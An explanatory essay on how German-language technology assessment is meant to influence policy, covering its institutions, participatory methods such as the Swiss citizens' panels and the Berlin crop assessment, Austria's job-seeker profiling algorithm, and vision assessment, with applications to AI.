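# How German-language technology assessment is meant to influence technology, and its application to AI

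## What technology assessment is and how it is meant to influence decisions

Technology assessment (TA) is research on the possible consequences of a technology, meant to inform decisions about it. Its German name, *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, includes the word for consequences, *Folgen*. TA researchers study both hoped-for benefits and unwanted side effects, and report their findings to parliaments, ministries, citizens or engineers. Germany, Austria and Switzerland have permanent TA institutes and a theoretical literature on TA that goes back to the 1970s. Its subjects have included nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

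TA researchers rarely use the term "theory of change", which evaluators use for the steps by which an activity should produce its effect and the assumptions behind each step. They write instead about impact, roles and "orientation". The causal chain below is therefore a reconstruction from their texts.

### Origins

The idea of technology assessment (TA) came from the United States Congress, where a House subcommittee asked in 1966 for an early warning system for the harmful effects of new technology. Members were arguing over money for space flight, supersonic aircraft and missile defence, and felt they lacked the technical knowledge to judge these projects. The term "technology assessment" probably first appeared in that subcommittee's report, according to *Struktur und Organisation von TA-Institutionen im internationalen Vergleich*, a comparison of TA institutions by the Swiss foundation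 TA-SWISS. Congress founded its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and closed it in 1995, when it had about 140 staff. The European offices took the OTA as their model, though none reached its size.

West Germany took longer to set up a similar office. The Christian Democrats, then in opposition, proposed one at the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in 1973, and the parties argued about it for the next sixteen years. According to *Back to the Roots* (Grunwald, Krings and colleagues, 2025), the public lost much of its trust in scientific experts during those years because of the anti-nuclear movement, the Chernobyl accident and protests against the release of genetically engineered organisms. By the end, the parties agreed that parliament needed advice but disagreed about who should control it. TAB's *About us* lists the three models under discussion in 1989. The Social Democrats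 wanted a scientific unit of about 15 people inside the Bundestag, and the Greens wanted a foundation. The governing Christian Democrats and Liberals, who had enough votes to decide the matter, wanted to commission an outside institute and leave it largely independent.

The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) opened in August 1990, when the Bundestag signed a contract with the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre. The centre's systems analysis department, which became the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in 1995, has run TAB from the start. The current contract lasts until August 2028.

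Austria's Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) in Vienna, by contrast, belongs to the Austrian Academy of Sciences, chooses its own topics and has traditionally advised ministries more than parliament. In 2004 the institutions of the three countries founded the Netzwerk Technikfolgenabschätzung (NTA). By 2020 it had 40 institutional and about 250 individual members.

### What TA researchers are trying to achieve

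Armin Grunwald, who has headed ITAS since 1999 and TAB since 2002, has written much of the theory. His account is the fullest available, but it also describes his own institutions. In the long interview *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026), he defines TA by its aim of more reflexivity in how a society shapes and uses technology. Reflexivity here means the capacity of decision-makers and the public to examine their own aims, assumptions and alternatives. On this definition, a study can succeed without stopping or promoting anything, if the people who decide afterwards understand their options better.

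Grunwald describes three dimensions of technology assessment. Anticipation means trying to describe a technology's consequences before they occur. Inclusion means bringing in the knowledge and values of the people the technology will affect. Management of complexity means deciding what is relevant, since no study can trace every effect of, say, a new power grid on society.

He also distinguishes three settings by who receives the results. In policy advice, the readers are members of parliament and officials, who set safety standards, fund research and write regulation. In public dialogue, citizens and interest groups deliberate about a technology, often through participatory TA. In engineering, TA researchers work alongside developers while a product is still taking shape, an approach that overlaps with responsible research and innovation. The same methods can be used in different settings,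 but how they are expected to influence decisions differs, and this is most clearly documented for parliamentary advice.

### From a question to a decision

At TAB the procedure runs as follows.

1. A committee or parliamentary group of the Bundestag proposes a topic. TAB comments on whether researchers can study it. A panel of rapporteurs, one member from each parliamentary group, then selects topics by consensus, and the research committee takes the formal decision.
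2. TAB's researchers carry out the study, with commissioned expert opinions and workshops. Neither the Bundestag nor their employer may give them instructions.
3. They write a report that sets out several courses of action and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one.
4. The rapporteurs review the report, and the committee approves it for publication. Specialist committees discuss it, and the parliamentary groups debate it in plenary session.
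5. Some members see the problem differently or notice an option they had missed, and a law, a funding programme or a safety standard turns out other than it would have.

The Bundestag's rules and its contract with the institute set out every step up to the debate. A changed decision is hoped for, but TAB has no means of bringing it about and, under the role it has accepted, may not push for one.

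The roles of parliament and the researchers are deliberately separate. Grunwald distinguishes setting the agenda, a political task for parliament, from working through it, a scientific task for the researchers. The Bundestag (2025) gives a similar reason in its data handbook for placing the office outside the parliamentary administration: it wanted access to existing expertise, administrative flexibility and a lower risk of party influence.

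### Four premises

This chain holds only if consequences are at least partly foreseeable. Critics from Niklas Luhmann's school of sociological systems theory denied that they are, citing cases such as chlorofluorocarbons, whose makers had no idea of their effect on the ozone layer. Grunwald (2025), in *Technology assessment*, the translation of an older German essay, answers that people can still anticipate much by reasoning, above all the purposes for which a technology is developed, and that uncertainty about the rest is a reason for careful judgement. This is a fair but modest reply to the claim that nothing can be known. Consequences are also hard to foresee because they depend on behaviour as well as on machines. Grunwald (2025), in *Editorial*, notes that climate change comes from engines and power plants together with the habits of the billions of people who use the energy. TA results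 therefore take the form of if-then statements: if parliament adopts this rule and people respond in that way, then these effects are likely. Consequences are hardest to foresee when a technology is very new and still easy to steer. By the time they are known, the technology is hard to steer (the Collingridge dilemma).

Next, offering more options must be able to change what people choose. The classic German case is older than TAB. In 1979, when the country was bitterly split over nuclear reactors, the Bundestag set up an inquiry commission on future nuclear energy policy, made up of members of parliament and outside experts. In 1980 the commission described four energy paths reaching to about 2030, rather than voting for or against reactors. Two paths kept nuclear power, on different scales, and two replaced it with energy saving and renewable sources. The commission judged all four by their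 economic viability and their compatibility with the environment, society and international relations. Its majority advised parliament to postpone the long-term decision for about a decade, and in the meantime to promote energy saving and keep the nuclear option open.

A parliamentary body had now examined an energy supply without reactors and found it possible. Anyone who called nuclear expansion unavoidable had to argue against two worked-out alternatives. Germany passed its first phase-out law in 2002 and shut its last reactors in 2023, but this came after Chernobyl, Fukushima and several changes of government, so nobody can determine how much the commission contributed.

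Grunwald calls the premise that arguments count in politics crucial. He concedes that some will find it over-idealistic and that interests and lobbying are strong wherever TA operates, but he presents it as his conviction that argument "again and again factually does play a role". German authors raised doubts about this long ago, in essays that Grunwald and colleagues have collected and summarised. Renate Mayntz argued in 1986 that whether politicians accept TA depends on what they expect its results to imply for them politically and on where in government the advice arrives. Gotthard Bechmann added in 1992 that every assessment contains value judgements, so a politician who dislikes a result can always dismiss it as subjective. He feared that decision-makers would accept only what matched their existing goals, and that TA would become decoration for decisions already made. In 1999 Thomas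 Petermann turned the same doubts into practical advice. He argued that researchers have to take their findings out of the scientific context and politicians have to rebuild them in their own, so findings cannot simply be handed over.

Finally, a parliament that has changed its mind must be able to change the technology. In the 1960s and 1970s many planners assumed that it could, and imagined the state as a control room. Systems theorists rejected this view. They argued that modern society consists of subsystems such as science, business and law, each running by its own logic, with no centre that could steer the others. Grunwald accepts that there is no such centre, but argues that states do steer technology through research funding, technology transfer and regulation. He cites the rules that brought in unleaded petrol and then the catalytic converter. This is a good example, but it concerns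 car makers selling in a market that the state could regulate, so it is less reassuring where the developers are abroad.

### The honest broker and his influence

Grunwald calls TAB an "honest broker", the American political scientist Roger Pielke's term for an adviser who sets out several options with their consequences and leaves the choice to others. Grunwald contrasts this role with that of science academies, which often tell governments what to do. His preferred image is a mapmaker, who shows the roads and what lies along them so that the traveller can decide where to go.

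Funders and researchers expect TA to make a difference, which is hard to reconcile with staying neutral. Grunwald's *Role Concepts of Technology Assessment* describes proposals for TA's role that range from distant observer to active participant in social change. In the interview, he asks how someone who stays neutral could still influence events, and finds three ways.

One mechanism is the choice of what to study, because a question can draw attention before anyone has an answer. Grunwald's example is TAB's study of a long power blackout, published in 2011, which examined a scenario in which the power failed for at least two weeks across several federal states. It concluded that the supply of essential goods and services would break down within days. Grunwald says the study had an impact before its results came out, but he does not say which authorities or companies did anything differently.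 The case therefore shows that the mechanism is plausible, but not how strong it is.

Another way to influence decisions is to add alternatives, which Grunwald calls subversive. Politicians and companies like to present a favoured plan as the only one possible. An adviser who documents a second workable plan shows that the first is a preference, and gives opponents something to campaign for. People may also judge the older options differently once they can compare them with a new one. The energy paths had this effect on the nuclear debate without anyone on the commission having to declare nuclear power wrong.

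The broker also attaches arguments to the options. A TAB report on ways to power ships would be of little use if it treated every fuel as equally good, so it compares their costs, emissions and risks. Some options are then better than others by a criterion such as sustainability. If members of parliament find the reasons convincing, they will tend to favour those options without being told to. This is probably the strongest of Grunwald's mechanisms, and the one that depends most on arguments having influence in politics. It also brings values into the supposedly neutral report.

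### How much influence anyone has measured

European TA institutes tried to settle what "impact" means in a joint project called TAMI. According to ITAS's *Technology Assessment in Europe*, the project ran from 2002 to 2003 with funding from the European Commission. Its typology separates three kinds of impact: raising knowledge, as when a member of parliament learns of a risk; forming attitudes, as when a party rethinks its position; and initiating action, as when a ministry drafts a rule. The typology corrected the habit of looking only for new laws, since a report can matter a good deal without producing one. It also made failure difficult to detect, because almost any competent report raises somebody's knowledge.

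Most of the available figures measure how much TAB's reports are used. Between 1991 and 2009 the research committee, which is TAB's client, was the lead committee for 26 of the 53 referrals that the Bundestag counts. Between 2010 and 2016 it led on only 8 of 24, behind the economics committee with 10. In that period 22 committees, from defence to sport, dealt with TAB reports in some capacity, so the reports reach beyond the specialists who order them. In its latest activity report, TAB (2026) lists eight full studies and six shorter ones completed in 2024 and 2025, along with monthly meetings with the rapporteurs, and describes the growing response to its work through website visits, social media reach and press coverage. None of these figures compares decisions that members made with a TAB report to similar decisions they made without one, so they can't show whether the reports had an effect.

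Early warning is difficult partly because of a dilemma that Bechmann described in a 1994 essay and that better statistics cannot remove. If a warning works, the harm never happens, and nobody can tell whether it would have. The warning turns out to be right if people ignore it and the harm occurs, but by then it has failed to prevent anything.

Some conditions for influence are better understood than its size. In *Wissenschaftliche Technikfolgenabschätzung*, Nentwich (2023), writing from inside the Vienna institute, notes that researchers who choose their own topics must work harder for political impact than those with a commission, because they first have to awaken their readers' interest. He adds that more academic TA-related research projects usually last longer than politicians can or want to wait. On both counts, TAB's arrangement, in which parliament asks the question, looks better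 designed for influence. More than twenty years after TAMI, ways of measuring influence are still being developed. TATuP's *TA Focus* (2026), the news pages of the field's journal, reports that ITAS has developed an online platform to help researchers find out what effect citizen participation has on research and on institutions.

### Is the neutrality real?

The oldest objection to TA is that it is technocratic, because it lets experts settle political questions while appearing only to inform. The British sociologist Brian Wynne raised it in the 1970s. Grunwald traces its persistence to the position of TA offices, which work close to parliaments and depend on them for money, while many sociologists of science prefer to criticise the system from outside. By 1992 Petermann had compiled complaints from social scientists and philosophers that TA feigned an objectivity it could not have, treated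 technology as a force that develops by itself, overlooked alternatives and tended to affirm whatever technology was coming.

In *Breaking the myth of neutrality*, Delvenne and Parotte (2018) renewed the criticism of neutrality from within the TA community. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that democracy depends on open conflict between opponents who accept each other's right to exist. If she is right, an adviser who claims to be neutral in that conflict is hiding a position in it. Delvenne and Parotte argue that TA "does not only have politics, it also is politics", so they want TA institutions to state their political identities openly.

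The history of the American office lends them some support. OTA's last two directors presented it as only supplying information, without evaluating or recommending anything. Observers told TA-SWISS that when the Republicans won Congress in 1994 and looked for savings, this restraint made it harder to explain what OTA offered that the parliamentary research service did not. Its caution had also failed to end suspicions, dating from the 1970s, that it leaned towards the Democrats, although outside observers consistently praised its impartiality. One closure proves little, especially as the vote was fairly close and several of OTA's supporters were absent, but it does count against the idea that neutrality keeps an office safe.

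In his reply, Grunwald concedes that evaluation is unavoidable. He had already written in 1999 that TAB, whose statutes bar it from making recommendations, cannot cleanly separate description from prescription, because the choice of terms already carries values. There is wide agreement in the field, he says, that researchers should evaluate openly. They should name and justify their criteria and state results conditionally, in the form "if you care about this, then that option does better". Readers who reject a criterion can then see exactly where they disagree with the report, and elected politicians still decide whether to accept the condition. TA is neutral in this sense about the choice between the options, but Grunwald says it has to take a stand when a movement wants to exclude groups of people from civil rights or abolish democracy, because inclusion is among TA's own foundations.

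This deals well with hidden values inside a report, but less well with the choice of which reports get written. TAB's consensus rule prevents any one party from using TAB for its own ends, but it also lets a single parliamentary group keep an awkward topic off the list. Grunwald himself mentions the risk that researchers will keep quiet for fear of losing funding, because an institute that openly criticised the goal of economic growth might endanger its budget.

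Delvenne and Parotte have since moderated their position somewhat. In a later handbook chapter, *TA and democratic theories*, they say they are not calling for conflict to replace deliberation, and they treat the boundary between the two as one that can be crossed. TAB would in any case find their original advice hard to follow, because every parliamentary group must agree to both its topics and its finished reports. If the office declared a political identity, it would probably lose that agreement with its next report.

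## Public participation and responsible research and innovation

TAB leaves value judgements to members of parliament. Since the 1980s, TA institutes have also practised participatory TA, which involves citizens and interest groups in the assessments, partly in response to criticism that TA was technocratic. Responsible research and innovation (RRI) applies the same idea to research and development.

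### Why ask citizens at all?

One argument for public participation is that it makes an assessment more accurate, because citizens know things that experts do not. A nurse, for example, can tell which parts of a ward's routine a care robot would disrupt, while the engineers who built the robot usually can't. The American philosopher John Dewey, on whom TA authors often draw, compared the citizen to the wearer of a shoe, who knows best that it pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it.

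People who will live with a technology also have a right to be heard, even if they know nothing the experts have missed. On this argument from fairness, participation matters in itself. An assessment of care robots that consulted no patients would be unfair even if all its findings were correct.

Public participation is also meant to make decisions more legitimate. Experts can estimate how many crimes a camera system would prevent, but their expertise can't determine how much loss of privacy that justifies. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that people can argue about such questions rationally, and that a decision gains legitimacy when citizens have been able to test the reasons for it in open discussion. In 1968 he proposed a "pragmatist" model of policy advice, in which scientists and politicians continually question each other in front of an informed public.

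Grunwald and Saretzki (2020), in *Democracy and technology assessment*, trace participatory TA to Dewey and Habermas. They name only two functions of participation, better knowledge and greater legitimacy, but the right to be heard deserves separate treatment because a procedure can respect it and still produce neither. They report that Habermas conceded that real societies did not meet the conditions of his model, but they argue that the ideal still holds and that TA therefore has a reason to improve those conditions by working openly and inclusively. This position is coherent, though it doesn't establish how well participation works in the meantime. They also admit that TA rests on a "non-trivial" conviction that a democratic process will also produce the best results.

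### The Swiss citizens' panels

The Swiss PubliForum is a form of participatory TA that TA-SWISS and its predecessor adapted from the Danish consensus conference, in which a small group of laypeople questions experts and then writes a report. The first PubliForum, in May 1998, dealt with "Electricity and Society". Another met in Bern from 4 to 7 June 1999 to discuss genetic engineering and food, and a third considered transplant medicine in November 2000.

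1. The organisers choose a topic and recruit a panel of citizens with no professional stake in it.
2. The panel decides which questions it wants answered. On transplants, these included how to allocate scarce organs and how to define death. It also chooses the experts who should answer them.
3. The experts appear before the panel at a hearing that lasts two days.
4. The citizens write a report with their own conclusions. They aim for consensus, but can record minority views.

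Laypeople thus control both the questions and the conclusions, which is unusual in policy advice. The organisers still control the topic, and this matters because it limits what a panel can question. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares the electricity panel with a French citizens' conference held a month later on genetically modified crops and food, and its subtitle includes the phrase "the importance of framing the issue". A panel on electricity and society can ask whether the country needs so much electricity, while a panel on one type of crop has to start from that crop.

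*Consensus Conferences* (Skorupinski, Baranzke and colleagues, 2007), a case study of the 1999 panel, treats genetically modified food as a prototype of the topics that depend on public involvement. The panel's conclusions were not binding, so if it influenced Swiss policy, it did so by showing politicians and newspaper readers what ordinary people conclude after questioning experts for several days. An opinion poll can't show this, because most respondents have not spent days questioning experts. But a few dozen citizens are too few to represent a population, so their report is better evidence of which arguments people still accept after discussion than of what the majority wants.

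### The Berlin assessment of herbicide-resistant crops

The first large participatory assessment in Germany included the parties to the conflict in the discussion, whereas a citizens' panel hears them as witnesses. The Social Science Research Center Berlin (WZB) ran it from February 1991 to June 1993 to assess crops genetically engineered to resist herbicides. Farmers can spray a field of such crops with a chemical that kills every other plant. The research ministry paid about 1.6 million marks for the project. The sociologist Wolfgang van den Daele led it with the geneticist Alfred Pühler and the ecologist Herbert Sukopp.

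About 50 people took part at the beginning and 60 by the end: scientists, officials, company representatives and members of environmental and consumer groups. According to *Transgenic Herbicide-Resistant Crops* (van den Daele, Pühler and Sukopp 1997), the companies hesitated to take part because they feared a public scolding, and the environmental groups because they feared that their presence would lend legitimacy to the technology. The organisers failed to recruit farmers, although an association of small farmers belonged to the environmental side. Of roughly 400,000 marks in fees for expert reports, about 30 per cent went to the environmental groups and their institutes, and about 45 per cent to critics of the technology as a whole, which was generous by the standards of such exercises.

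From the first conference, the participants disagreed about what question the assessment should ask. The environmental groups wanted to start from the problem of weed control and compare herbicides with organic farming and other methods. The organisers started from the technology and asked what consequences it might have. They argued that the groups' approach would at least double the work, but as a concession they commissioned one report on weed control in organic farming. The groups accepted this for the time being.

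The experts then wrote some twenty reports, and a participant from the opposing side commented on each. After the discussions, the WZB staff arranged the arguments on each dispute as a sequence of claims and replies and drafted a conclusion. Participants could accept the draft or say exactly where it was wrong. In one dispute, the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute in Freiburg, argued that inserting a foreign gene disturbs a plant's other genes in a way that natural changes do not. Geneticists answered that "jumping genes", which move around within plants anyway, cause comparable disturbances. After 32 numbered steps, the organisers concluded that there was no evidence of a special risk of this kind, and the critics who attended the final conference accepted this "as far as we know today".

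The remaining eight environmental groups had already withdrawn at the opening of the final conference in June 1993. They gave four main reasons. Unpaid participation took too much of their time. Companies and scientists in the procedure had applied to release herbicide-resistant plants without telling the others. There were too many conference documents to check. And the WZB staff had too much influence over the summary, which the groups did not trust to be impartial. The groups offered to stay if they could have about a fifth of the final report for a dissenting opinion and 50,000 marks to write it. The organisers replied that the money had run out.

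Van den Daele and colleagues took the complaint about the companies seriously. A year earlier, when one firm planned to apply for a field trial of sugar beet, most participants thought the application would endanger the procedure. The firm agreed to wait until after the final conference, which the organisers then postponed by half a year. Van den Daele and colleagues nevertheless thought that no company could join an assessment if it had to stop work on its product for several years. They insisted that participants control the process, not its result. They thought nobody could legitimately leave a fair procedure because its findings were unwelcome, although they conceded that leaving can be rational for a group that depends on public protest.

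The critics' account comes from the sociologist Bernhard Gill, who had spoken for the Gene-Ethical Network, a campaign group that withdrew early. His *Partizipative Technikfolgenabschätzung* (1993) describes a stack of draft conclusions about 20 centimetres high, some of which arrived at the last minute. The chemical company Ciba-Geigy had said at the start that it would do without the technology, then surprised the other participants with a press release about herbicide-resistant soybeans. Gill reports that van den Daele told the final conference he was "no political eunuch" and had wanted to talk the groups out of "senseless resistance". Gill concludes that the procedure imitated a real decision, with all the pressure and inequality of one, and so left no freedom to think about other kinds of agriculture, yet it had no influence on what companies or regulators did.

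Both accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute, but they agree on most of the events. The organisers have the better case on the factual questions. Their method forced each side to answer the other, and Gill himself says that several of the industry's claims were badly weakened. Their choice of question is harder to defend. German law allowed a crop to be banned because of a proven risk, but not because nobody needed it, so an assessment that started from the technology put the burden of proof on the technology's critics. Van den Daele and colleagues admit that their programme led them to underestimate normative and political issues. *Democratising the Policy Process on the Environmental Release of Genetically Modified Organisms*, which discusses van den Daele's interpretation, adds that decisions under uncertainty need a different process from decisions about known risks. When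 nobody can yet say what might go wrong, requiring critics to prove their case favours the developer.

Measured against the three arguments for participation, the Berlin procedure did best on knowledge. It gave the critics a hearing, but the companies made the important decisions elsewhere. It did worst on legitimacy, because one party to the conflict rejected the outcome. Even the gain in knowledge was mostly limited to the procedure itself, as the Öko-Institut went on publicly using its argument about inserted genes.

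### From constructive TA to RRI

The Berlin participants were assessing products that companies had already developed. Constructive TA, which Arie Rip and other Dutch researchers devised in the 1980s and 1990s, starts the assessment earlier, during design. It draws on social constructivism, a theory in the sociology of technology which holds that engineers, users, investors and regulators negotiate the form of a technology. If so, others can join the negotiation. Researchers bring prospective users and critics together with the designers to discuss how people might use or resist a product, and repeat this as the design changes. This is a practical answer to the Collingridge dilemma because designers can make many small corrections before changes become expensive, rather than relying on one early forecast.

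RRI turned this into a policy for research in general, and the European Commission wrote it into its funding programme Horizon 2020. The best-known definition, which Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published in 2013, has four dimensions: anticipation, inclusion, reflection and responsiveness. The first two also appear in Grunwald's account of TA. Reflection is close to his reflexivity, but in RRI researchers examine their own work. Responsiveness means that they change the direction of their work when the other three dimensions give them a reason to.

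The effect depends on responsiveness, which means that someone with authority over the design must be willing to change it and still have the time and money to do so. A project can hold workshops and write scenarios for years without changing anything, which is roughly what the companies in the Berlin assessment did.

Grunwald is sympathetic to work of this kind. In their interview, he and Frigo discuss the large share of TA that now takes place in engineering, which he suspects would be the largest branch if one counted every environmental life-cycle analysis. But he warns that even an AI system built for a purpose everyone approves of may have ethically or legally unacceptable consequences as it spreads and is used. He refers to the German Ethics Council's 2023 report on AI, which describes such consequences in several fields. For instance, a school might buy software to help pupils learn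 and then use its records to rank them.

A project team is also not entitled to decide every question its technology raises. Grunwald leaves questions such as the effects on the labour market to policy advice, because they are matters for democratic politics. Consulting twenty users can help a team build a better product, but neither the users nor the engineers have a mandate to decide for everyone else whether that product should replace a profession.

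### Citizens and language models in Switzerland

TA-SWISS is now applying participatory methods to AI. Its *Jahresbericht* for 2025 describes a study of how large language models change the skills people need at school, at work and in public administration. The project began in September 2025 and was scheduled to end in November 2026. The team planned experiments in schools, discussion groups with interested parties, and a deliberation in which citizens say what they expect from these changes.

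The deliberation is also meant to test whether language models can help citizens deliberate. This is worth trying, since summarising hundreds of contributions is slow. In the Berlin assessment, however, the environmental groups lost confidence in the people who wrote the summaries. A model that summarises the citizens' views would have the same influence over the result as those people had, and its summary would be harder to question than one written by a WZB researcher in the same room.

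The study starts from the question of what people should still be able to do, which is closer to what the Berlin groups had asked for. This is a question about education and work, in which language models are one influence among others.

### The Austrian employment algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, provides the best-documented case of TA applied to an automated system in the German-speaking countries. Bachberger-Strolz recounts in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz* that around 2015, unemployment was rising faster than the budget for helping people back to work, and officials began to discuss how to target the money. The AMS commissioned a statistical model that estimated each job-seeker's chances of finding work from past records. The agency tested the model from the end of 2018 and planned to introduce it nationwide at the start of 2021.

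The model sorted people into three groups. Those in the high group had at least a 66 per cent chance of working for three months within the next seven months. Those in the low group had less than a 25 per cent chance of working for six months within the next two years. Everyone else was in the middle group, which was to receive the most support, including expensive training. An adviser made the final decision.

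These thresholds would produce some mistakes even if every probability were exactly right. Up to a third of the high group would fail to find work in time, and some of the low group, though fewer than one in four, would have found it. The estimates also reproduced inequalities in the labour market. In the version the developers documented in 2018, being a woman lowered the short-term score, as did being a citizen of a country outside the EU. Having to care for children or relatives lowered it further, but only for women. These deductions reflected the fact that employers had hired such people less often, whether or not that was fair. A deduction could move a woman from the high group to the middle one, where she would get more help, or from the middle group to the low one, where she would get less.

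ITA in Vienna studied the system with computer scientists from the city's technical university. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) gave their paper *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* the subtitle "How Austerity Politics Are Made Effective", which points to a political choice within the technical one. Concentrating money on the middle group makes sense if the aim is to achieve the most placements per euro, but the low group should come first if the aim is to help those in greatest need. The choice between these aims cannot be made statistically, and Habermas wanted the public to discuss judgements of this kind.

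In *AMS Algorithm on trial*, a short dossier for policymakers, Allhutter, Fischer and Mager (2020) called for training in the use of algorithms, full transparency about their effects, and social participation. The dossier appeared in February 2020, about five years after the first discussions of the algorithm and more than a year after testing began. By then job-seekers could mostly have commented on a finished model, whereas in 2015 they could have said a good deal about whether to sort people by their chances of finding work at all.

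The data protection authority stopped the system in August 2020, saying it lacked a legal basis and amounted to prohibited profiling. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS that December, but the authority appealed to the Higher Administrative Court, which overturned the judgment and ordered a new review. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the judges found that advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the score. They allowed no further ordinary appeal, though an extraordinary one remained possible.

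The ruling came too late to help the AMS. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, losing about 2.5 million euros, and will not revive it. The head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, blamed "public prejudgments" for damaging the debate.

This case is hard to count as a success for TA, even though the system disappeared after ITA criticised it. The authority acted under data protection law, and there is no record that ITA's work prompted it to act. The courts examined whether a human made the decision. They did not have to decide whether the middle group deserved the most money, which was the central question in ITA's criticism, so that question remains open for the next system.

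### When the developer is far away

Kopf also said that an employment service would today probably use AI in place of the old regression model. It might rent a general-purpose language model from an American company. Constructive TA and RRI both assume that the designers take part, or are at least willing to listen. Ciba-Geigy and Hoechst sent people to Berlin, faced their critics for two years and still made their plans elsewhere. A company on another continent, competing with several rivals to release its next model, has even less reason to wait for a citizens' panel in Bern or Vienna. If van den Daele was right that no firm could risk pausing for an assessment, this applies even more to a firm that releases new models every few months.

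The best reply is that much of the design happens after the model leaves the company. The employment service decides which tasks to give it, what data it may see, whether an adviser sees the score before or after meeting the job-seeker, and how people can complain. These choices are local, and the people they affect are easy to find and invite. The service also answers to Austrian courts and ministers, who can make it respond. On this view, participation should move from the developer to the organisation that uses the model, and start before that organisation signs the contract. The history of the AMS algorithm supports this, because its most contested features, the three groups and the priority for the middle one, were Austrian policy and would have been just as contested if the system had used a foreign model.

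The reply covers only part of the problem. An employment service can restrict a model or refuse to buy it, but it can't retrain it. If all the available models share a fault, the people consulted will only find that fault again, however well the consultation is run. Many people also use AI without an organisation such as an employment service or school to set the terms of use. A teenager who confides in an AI companion, a chatbot that people treat as a friend or confidant, is one example. TA-SWISS scheduled a study of AI companions to run from August 2026 to March 2028. Citizens can still deliberate about what such products should be allowed to do, but they would have to address their conclusions to parliament or to the company that makes the product.

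## Vision assessment: studying claims about future technology

The participants in the Berlin assessment could argue about herbicide-resistant crops because companies had already bred some. Around 2000, politicians began asking TA researchers about technologies that nobody had built yet. The researchers responded with vision assessment, which examines what claims about a future technology assume, who uses them and what effects they have in the present. A vision in this sense is a picture of a future technology and the society it is supposed to create. Its promoters usually want others to help make it real.

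### Nanotechnology before there were products

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In the 1980s the American engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of tiny machines that would assemble things atom by atom. Some people expected these machines to bring near-paradise, while others feared "grey goo", a scenario in which self-copying machines consume the planet. People also debated human enhancement, the use of technology to raise physical or mental abilities beyond the normal range.

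TAB had to take a position on these ideas in a study of nanotechnology for the Bundestag. Lösch writes in *Vision Assessment sozio-epistemischer Praktiken* that the ideas unsettled TA researchers because they resembled science fiction but nobody could dismiss them. In the United States they shaped research policy and coverage in the serious press. The usual methods didn't help, because conventional risk assessment needs data and there were almost none. Members of parliament in Britain and Germany still wanted guidance, as Grunwald and Frigo discuss in their interview.

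Researchers could observe the debate, which was already having consequences. Sand (2019) points out in *On "not having a future"* that people gave nanotechnology a meaning before any concrete artefact existed, and that Drexler's campaigning influenced research policy, however far-fetched his machines were.

### How an assessment proceeds

Grunwald originally divided the work into analysis, evaluation and "management" of visions. With the later additions from Karlsruhe, the procedure has four steps.

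1. Researchers identify the vision in research programmes, speeches and press reports, and work out what meaning it gives to a technology that does not exist yet. An American government brochure of 1999, for example, promoted nanotechnology as "Shaping the World Atom by Atom".
2. They lay open its assumptions. Some are factual, such as the belief that engineers will be able to control matter this precisely. Others are values, such as the belief that more control over matter is a good thing.
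3. They trace who uses the vision and to what effect: who cites it to win funding, which research groups form around it, and who feels obliged to oppose it.
4. They report the findings to politicians and the public, who can then negotiate over the vision as a proposal and are less likely to mistake it for a prediction.

The expected influence comes from the last step and depends on arguments counting in politics, a premise Grunwald considers crucial for all TA.

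Forecasters, by contrast, try to predict what will happen. Scenario-builders describe several possible futures, often a best and a worst case, and work out the consequences of each. Lösch argues that visions are too vague, speculative and contested to support sound scenarios.

Judging whether a vision is feasible is a different task, and TA researchers tried it first. In *Einleitung*, the introduction to a 2022 volume on vision assessment, Heil, Frey and colleagues recall that many nanotechnology visions were too futuristic for such a "reality check", and that a vision's realism turned out to have little to do with its influence. The idea of self-replicating nanorobots affected debates in science, business and politics, although people could discuss it without believing in it literally. Its vagueness helped, because everyone could interpret it to suit their own interests, and the resulting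 arguments about opportunities and risks influenced funding and investment. Heil and colleagues still call a realistic evaluation of a vision's promises indispensable, but say it cannot show what influence the vision has.

### From what visions say to what people do with them

The method's first major publication was *Vision Assessment*, a 2000 book edited by John Grin and Armin Grunwald. Early studies concentrated on the content of visions. Grunwald later widened this approach into hermeneutic TA (hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation), which studies debates about the future to learn about the present. When people argue about care robots, for instance, they also have to say what they mean by good care, and a researcher can clarify this long before the robots are in use.

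Grunwald makes modest claims for this work. He says that the more speculative the supposed consequences are, the less they can guide concrete political decisions. Hermeneutic TA clarifies terms and identifies what is really new and what is at stake, giving later assessments a better starting point. This is plausible, but it makes the influence of such a study very hard to trace, since any benefit would appear years later in somebody else's report.

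A group at ITAS, working on visions since 2012, came to think that interpreting them was not enough, because a text can be full of promises and have no effect on anyone. The group therefore studies visions as "socio-epistemic practices". Hausstein and Lösch (2020), in *Clash of Visions*, define these as practices that change knowledge and social order at the same time. In 2017 Arianna Ferrari and Andreas Lösch applied this idea to smart grids and cultured meat. Smart grids are electricity networks that use digital communication to balance supply and demand, and their supporters want to rebuild a system that everyone already depends on. Cultured meat, grown from animal cells, was then little more than a promise.

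From these and other case studies the group derived four functions of an influential vision:

- It connects present and future, so that a current problem looks solvable in the light of what is to come.
- It gives people with different interests something to discuss.
- It helps them form new networks.
- It activates them by making them responsible for bringing the future about. This includes opponents, who have to justify their refusal and sometimes cooperate without conviction.

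The vision of the smart grid is an example of how knowledge and social order change together. In field experiments, participants with very different skills used this vision as a common point of reference. It helped them produce new knowledge about the obstacles to such a grid and work together in new ways that nobody could have planned. According to Hausstein and Lösch, this can happen even when some of those involved do not share the vision's promises.

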